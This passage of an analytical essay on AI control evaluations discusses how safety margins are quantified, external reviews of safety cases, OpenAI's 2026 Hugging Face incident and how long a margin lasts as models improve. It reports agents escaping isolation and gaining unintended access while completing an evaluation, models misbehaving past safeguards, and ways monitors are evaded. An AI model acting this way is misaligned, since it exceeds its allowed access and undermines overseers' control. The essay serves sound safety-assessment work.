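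The warning is fair, and a margin makes the danger worse because a number can look like proof of diligence. The criticism about timing applies less to a control evaluation, which deliberately takes the model as it is and tests whether the surrounding safeguards would hold. But the developer designs the protocol and could start the safety case while designing it. It might then discover early on, for example, that it is keeping no records for estimating staff response times.

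Changes to AI systems can also invalidate a finished argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and that outside suppliers may update a model without notice. A safety case for a protocol should therefore name the model versions it covers, including the monitor's.

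### An outside review

Outsiders are better placed than the developer to find gaps in such an argument, as a review of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases shows. The 2025 safety case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Its central premise was that to do this, a model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

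Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months on the review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for *defeaters*, meaning doubts that could overturn a claim, until no credible ones remain. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and setting it out clearly.

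Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in definitions. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so they had to adopt their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether the "model" meant only the language model or also its tools and memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a small research group or by a company of about 185,000 people. It also wasn't clear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. Without clear definitions, a reader can't know which system or which harm a margin refers to.

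The reviewers also challenged the central premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth, so ordinary oversight evidently doesn't prevent every disastrous change.

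CrowdStrike is a stronger counterexample than Knight Capital, whose loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so DeepMind could answer that a model making deliberate attacks would arouse suspicion that an honest mistake does not. But the safety case claimed that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and it offered little evidence beyond an analogy, so even one clear counterexample seriously weakens the claim.

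Barrett and colleagues also tried to weigh the evidence formally, using a branch of probability theory that measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. The two people who did this found that it made them examine the evidence more carefully, but the resulting numbers were not directly useful. When a safety case reports its confidence in a control evaluation as a percentage, a reviewer would probably learn more from the definition of failure, the list of premises and the raw results of each campaign than from that percentage.

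### Whether the numbers are too precise

A sceptic could say that 1.26 is false precision. Its second decimal place depends on a β_U that somebody partly made up, and a different choice can change the verdict:

| β_U | Confident capacity | Margin against a demand of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.97 | 1.49 |
| 0.4 | 2.52 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 1.81 | 0.91 |

An assessor who wanted a pass could choose 0.4 over 0.6 without lying. Pilch and colleagues warn that basing decisions solely on calculated risk gives only an "illusion" that nobody has exercised judgement. They want such figures to inform a decision, alongside an open account of what the analysts don't know. The National Academies' committee likewise insists that QMU will continue to rely on expert judgement and can't become a "black box" of formulas.

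The usual reply is that the judgement is made either way. A committee that calls a protocol "sufficient" has also made assumptions about the opponent and about its own ignorance, but outsiders cannot see them. When critics can see the calculation, they can argue that β_U should be 0.6, or that the demand should be 4, and everyone can see how the result changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes a modest version of this argument. It describes its uplift model as a "toy model" with very uncertain parameters and says that this is generally more helpful than no model, but calls for caution where the conclusion is sensitive to the details. It also concedes that piling up cautious assumptions can lead to false alarms that burden companies for no benefit.

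The reply works only if the developer publishes the inputs. A figure of 1.26 alone doesn't show the assumptions behind it, and is arguably worse than the word "sufficient" because it sounds like a measurement. It would be more honest to round the margin to 1.3 and report the conditions under which the claim fails. With a demand of 2, the claim holds as long as β_U is below about 0.54. With a β_U of 0.4, it holds as long as the opponent's attack is equivalent to less than about two and a half weeks of red-team work. A reader who doubts either condition can reject the claim without proposing a better number.

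Sometimes there is too little data for these estimates. Miller notes that Sandia's engineers may decide that a set of results doesn't justify a rigorous statistical analysis. If no red team has beaten a protocol, the median and both βs would be guesses. The developer should instead report how strong an attack the protocol has withstood and how many independent campaigns it faced.

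## Checking the margin against incidents, outside testers and better models

A control evaluation measures the margin of one protocol against one opponent on the date of the test. Later incidents, outside testing of the safeguards, or a stronger model from the developer can show that a figure such as the 1.26 in the earlier example was too high or no longer applies.

### A load the developer had not planned for

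OpenAI had underestimated the demand before its July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. It explained in August that it had until then concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its leading models and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest workloads because they could combine capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and the incident began in an unmonitored run, an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

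That ranking probably looked sensible, since an isolated evaluation seems to offer an attacker very little, but the agents gained more access than OpenAI had intended. They also didn't need to be hostile to OpenAI to be dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes their actions to attempts to complete the evaluation. An estimate of demand that covered only models with a hostile goal would have left these agents out.

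The agents' skill should have been less of a surprise. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. The analysis appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure and so had the benefit of hindsight, but the measurements it relies on were older. Epoch concedes that the exact details would have been hard to foresee. A developer can therefore base the demand on measured capability in every workload, even if it cannot predict where an attack will start.

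Axios reports that OpenAI also saw warning signs weeks before the breach. A developer can decide in advance how many near misses like these would contradict its claim, so it doesn't have to wait for harm to occur before testing that claim.

For example, a control evaluation might find that the first layer of monitoring misses 10% of attacks. Over the next few months, models try to cross a boundary 20 times in ordinary work, and later layers detect five attempts that the first layer missed. If the 10% were correct and the attempts were independent, five or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be a reasonable point to order a new evaluation. Counting only completed harms would take much longer to expose a wrong estimate. If a protocol is claimed to fail in 5% of attacks, and the claim is correct, ten attacks will produce two or more harmful outcomes about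 9% of the time, so even two would not clearly contradict the claim.

A low miss rate in ordinary work wouldn't confirm the margin, though, because misbehaviour there is usually less determined than a planned attack.

Incident totals are harder to interpret. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Even if a court accepts that number, nobody can calculate a rate from it without the number of runs. The total also depends on how well the company monitored its models. If better monitoring raises the share of incidents that a developer notices from 30% to 60%, its reported total will double without any change in its models.

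### What a replay can test

According to The Tribune, OpenAI later ran the agents' recorded behaviour through its expanded monitors. The monitors raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped isolation and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face.

That is a large margin in time. If staff took the full 30 minutes to pause the activity, they would have about 29.5 hours left. The protocol would have stopped even an attack that needed a little over one hour after the escape, so an opponent would have to work about 30 times as fast to beat it. An opponent that was seven times as fast and also took the monitors seven times as long to notice would use up nearly the whole margin. But if the developer counts the escape as the failure, the margin is negative, because the alert came after it.

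These figures apply to a single attack that has already happened. The recorded attack stays the same when new monitors are added, whereas a hostile model with information about them would probably change its attack. Failing the replay would prove the new monitors inadequate, but passing it doesn't show how they would handle a harder attack.

OpenAI had also studied the attack before it finished the new monitors, so it could have fitted them to that attack without making them much better at catching others. A developer with several incidents could reduce this problem by improving the monitors with some and testing them on the rest. The replay is also the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI points out that no independent validation has appeared.

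A developer can instead put the model back in the situation and let it act again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test. OpenAI had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, after it misbehaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards and ran the model again in a small set of environments where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

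The model acts afresh in this test, which allows some adaptation, but it may not misbehave the second time. Suppose it misbehaves in only 12 of 20 environments and the safeguards catch nine of those cases. Nothing gets past the safeguards in 17 of the 20 environments (85%), but their detection rate is nine out of 12 (75%). OpenAI notes that the model won't always repeat the same actions, but it doesn't give the counts needed to calculate either figure.

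Testers can learn about an opponent that adapts by giving the incident to a red team as the start of a new campaign and letting the team vary the attack until it works or time runs out.

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access to the long-running model. The Hugging Face incident happened in the same month, but it doesn't contradict that statement, which covered limited internal use under monitoring. The incident began in an unmonitored evaluation, and a record without incidents is evidence only about the settings that were monitored.

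### What an outside review is worth

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards during a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Weaknesses found in a limited review are still real. The limits matter much more when reviewers report no serious problem, because they may have been unable to find one or to publish it.

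Let q be the chance that reviewers find a serious weakness if there is one, and r the chance that the developer's redactions keep such a finding from the public. If the protocol is bad, the chance of a public report with no serious finding is

1 − q × (1 − r)

The table starts from even odds that the protocol is bad, and assumes that a good protocol always gets a clean report. The values of q and r are illustrative.

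| Review | q | r | Chance the protocol is bad, after a clean public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, nothing redacted | 80% | 0% | 17% |
| Thorough, half of serious findings redacted | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| Superficial, nothing redacted | 30% | 0% | 41% |
| Superficial, half of serious findings redacted | 30% | 50% | 46% |

The public therefore learns little more from a thorough but heavily redacted review than from a superficial one. The developer reads the full report, so it still benefits from the thoroughness.

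*Access* mainly affects q. In the pilot, the two researchers, one from each organisation, had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. These restrictions may have slowed the work, but the researchers could study the design directly.

*Time* affects q as well, because a shortage of it can make a review less reliable even when the review covers everything. Three weeks for two people is about a month and a half of work by one person. A separate outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident had even less. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigation's three researchers initially got two days on site and ended up with six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI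 agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

*Independence* includes choosing what to examine and whom to interview. Suppose five of a company's 50 engineers know about a serious weakness. If the reviewers choose ten engineers at random, they have a 69% chance of interviewing at least one of the five. If the company chooses the ten, the chance could be zero, even if the company isn't hiding anything. It might pick the people who know the official design best, while the weakness might be in an undocumented shortcut.

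OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, handled this better. It states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can then treat r as close to zero without seeing the redacted material. Companies have good reasons for some secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers, and they worry that reviewers could take confidential information to rivals. But stating whether the redactions affected the conclusions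 creates neither problem, so every such review should be required to do it.

The last condition is that someone *verifies the repairs*. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked. If a review led to four repairs, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all four worked would be 66%. Reviewers should at least repeat the successful attacks and then let a fresh team look for faults that the repairs introduced.

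METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The pilot therefore wouldn't measure the present system even if the repairs had been verified. The expansion may have increased the monitoring's capacity, but readers can't determine by how much from the pilot's findings.

### The evaluators OpenAI named in November

The four outside assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026 are *embedded evaluators*, researchers who work inside the company for a period. Some of their work examines how likely the models are to attempt harm, and some examines whether the safeguards would stop an attempt. Only the work on safeguards directly tests the margin from a control evaluation.

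| Evaluator | Subject | Main bearing on risk | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone could detect it | Attempts and detection | OpenAI may withhold some information and chooses which staff Apollo meets |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Attempts | Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Attempts and detection | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
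| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | Measurement of attempts | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much longer assessment than the summer pilot, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. Apollo will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Only the last question is directly about capacity. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week assessment of the company's evaluations after training.

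Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable, but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that OpenAI cannot have the final say over so much of an investigation and still call it independent.

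OpenAI gives evaluators internal resources, including source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints, so that they can "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to a statement quoted by ITPro. This could be far better access than an ordinary outside tester gets, even if an employee would have more. But unanticipated failures may well be in places the company would not think to show anyone, so advance approval of documents and interviewees weakens the review where it should help most.

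OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This partly makes up for the restrictions, because readers can estimate q better if they know what OpenAI withheld and whom it allowed Apollo to meet. If Apollo reports no serious problem, its account of those limits will matter about as much as the result.

### How long a margin lasts

Outside reviews take time, and developers may introduce stronger models before the results appear. If the opponent's strength doubles every T days and the protocol's capacity stays the same, a margin of m (as a ratio) falls to 1 after

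t = T × log₂(m) days

The base-2 logarithm of 1.26 is about 0.33, so the margin lasts for a third of a doubling.

| Margin at the test | Strength doubles every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 30 days | 41 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 89 days | 122 days | 365 days |
| 4 | 178 days | 243 days | 730 days |

If the opponent's strength doubled every four months, the margin of 1.26 would be gone in about 40 days. CNA reported the METR and Redwood findings 93 days after the date their assessment applied to. By then the opponent would have become 1.7 times as strong, so a margin of 1.26 at the start would have disappeared well before publication.

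Finding T is the hard part, because METR's time horizon measures task length, which is only a proxy for the strength of a model's attacks. When a model's time horizon doubles, its attack strength may grow by much more or much less than a factor of two. The 41 days would become 81 if attack strength grew with the square root of task length, and 20 if it grew with the square.

Measurements of task length are also uncertain for the strongest models. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. That range spans at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. Developers would get a more direct estimate of the doubling time by testing their own protocol against attacks from successive models.

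The smooth formula also doesn't show that demand jumps when the developer replaces the model. A model that has finished training doesn't become stronger every day, although new tools or information may make it more dangerous. If a new model arrives every three months and the underlying strength doubles every four months, each model is about 1.7 times as strong as the last. A margin of 1.26 might then hold for three months and disappear on the day of the replacement. Strength increases more gradually during training, so testers have to check saved copies along the way instead of waiting for the finished model.

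### Capacity can fall as demand rises

The protocol's capacity may change too, because it depends partly on the model that the protocol oversees. In an experiment described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents worked on ordinary tasks and sometimes pursued a second task at the same time. Another model, the monitor, reviewed their actions and tried to detect the second task. Its accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. If a developer upgrades the agent but keeps the old monitor, the monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of the attacks.

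Longer tasks can have the same effect. In its July post, OpenAI warned that every step of a long task can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A monitor that judges one action at a time may work well on ten-minute tasks but poorly on tasks that last for days. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also lose capacity if newer models revealed less of it, which is why Apollo's question about detectable reasoning matters for the margin.

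A margin runs out sooner if capacity falls. If demand doubles every four months while capacity halves every 12, the ratio of capacity to demand halves every three months, and a margin of 1.26 lasts about 30 days, compared with 41 if capacity stays constant. If capacity instead doubles every six months, the ratio halves every 12 months, and the margin lasts about four months.

OpenAI hopes for the second outcome. In August, it wrote that it expected models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models, so that the safeguards would improve as the models do. This is plausible, because a developer can use its strongest model for defence as well as for red-teaming. But the two sides need not improve equally fast. In the Backdoor Code game, attackers gained more from general capability than auditors did. A defender from the same family as the untrusted model may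 also share its blind spots. Developers should measure the growth of capacity separately instead of assuming that it will keep pace.

### When to test again

A developer should test again after any change that could make the measured demand too low or the measured capacity too high. It can list these triggers with the opponent's specification.

| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model becomes more capable | A checkpoint exceeds the specified level | New campaigns with a stronger red team |
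| The model gains access or tools | It can now edit shared code | Campaigns that use the new access |
| The opponent may know more | Models can read the monitor's instructions | Campaigns with a fully briefed red team |
| The defence changes | Fewer staff review alerts at night | The saved attacks, then a new campaign |
| Near misses contradict the margin | The first layer misses five of 20 attempts | A review of the specification and a full test |
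| An outsider finds a weakness | A reviewer reports a way past a monitor | The same attack after the repair, then a new campaign |
| The calculated lifetime ends | 41 days have passed | A new measurement of capability at least |

AI developers change their systems constantly, but they can keep testing manageable by matching each test to the change. A small software update may need only an automatic run of the saved attacks, including those taken from incidents. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that when a model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This suggests that such tests are informative. But they contain only known attacks, so changes to the model or its access call for a new testing campaign.

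A trigger also has to take effect before the developer is certain of a model's capability. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model *might* have critical cyber capability. It then extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluations involving tools to every use of Astra with tools. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until they met the stricter security standard. If the concern had been mistaken, the company would have lost time and money, but waiting for proof could have left a much stronger model under safeguards meant for a weaker one.

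Developers can anticipate some triggers by comparing the M/U ratio from one test to the next. *Use of the QMU Methodology* describes the ratio as most effective for tracking changes over time. For example, weapon designers can plot it against the age of the gas in a warhead's gas bottle to decide when to replace the bottle.

If the demand and its allowance both doubled every four months, the earlier protocol's M/U of 1.33 would fall to 1 after about 23 days, to 0.46 after 60 and to zero after 90. At zero, the best estimate of demand equals the best estimate of capacity. If a developer reported only that the ratio was above 1 on the day of the test, readers would not know how soon it would need to test again.

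A trend is meaningful only if the method stays the same. The National Academies' committee warned that the QMU method might change faster than the ageing warheads, and that analysts would have to account for this. AI developers have the same problem whenever they replace a red team or a scoring rule. If M/U falls from 1.5 to 0.9 after they hire a better red team, the protocol may be no weaker. They can separate the effect of the new team from any change in the protocol by having the old and new teams attack the same version once.

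### How large a buffer

A developer that waits until the margin reaches 1 has waited too long, because a new test and any repairs take time. Let I be the interval between tests and L the time needed to run the next one and fix what it finds. If demand grows steadily and capacity stays the same, the margin on the day of a test has to be at least

2^((I + L)/T)

If the developer tests every three months and needs six weeks for the next test and its repairs, it must rely on each result for up to four and a half months. If the opponent's strength doubles every four months, the developer needs a margin of about 2.2. If it doubles every 89 days, the developer needs about 2.9. The protocol with a margin of 1.26 had a median capacity of 8 red-team weeks. To reach 2.2 with the same uncertainty, its median capacity would have to rise to about 14 weeks, which could require much stricter limits on the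 model.

Testing more often reduces the buffer needed, but only up to a point. Even if the developer started each new test as soon as the last one finished, the six weeks of testing and repairs alone would require a margin of about 1.3 at four months per doubling, slightly more than the 1.26 available.

The developer could also keep each new model, and each more capable checkpoint, out of the protocol until it has passed a new test. Better models then can't raise demand between tests, so the buffer only has to cover other changes, such as the model learning more about its monitors. This causes delays. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale, and it described the cost and delay of its new security standards as "great". A developer unwilling to wait needs the larger margin before it starts.
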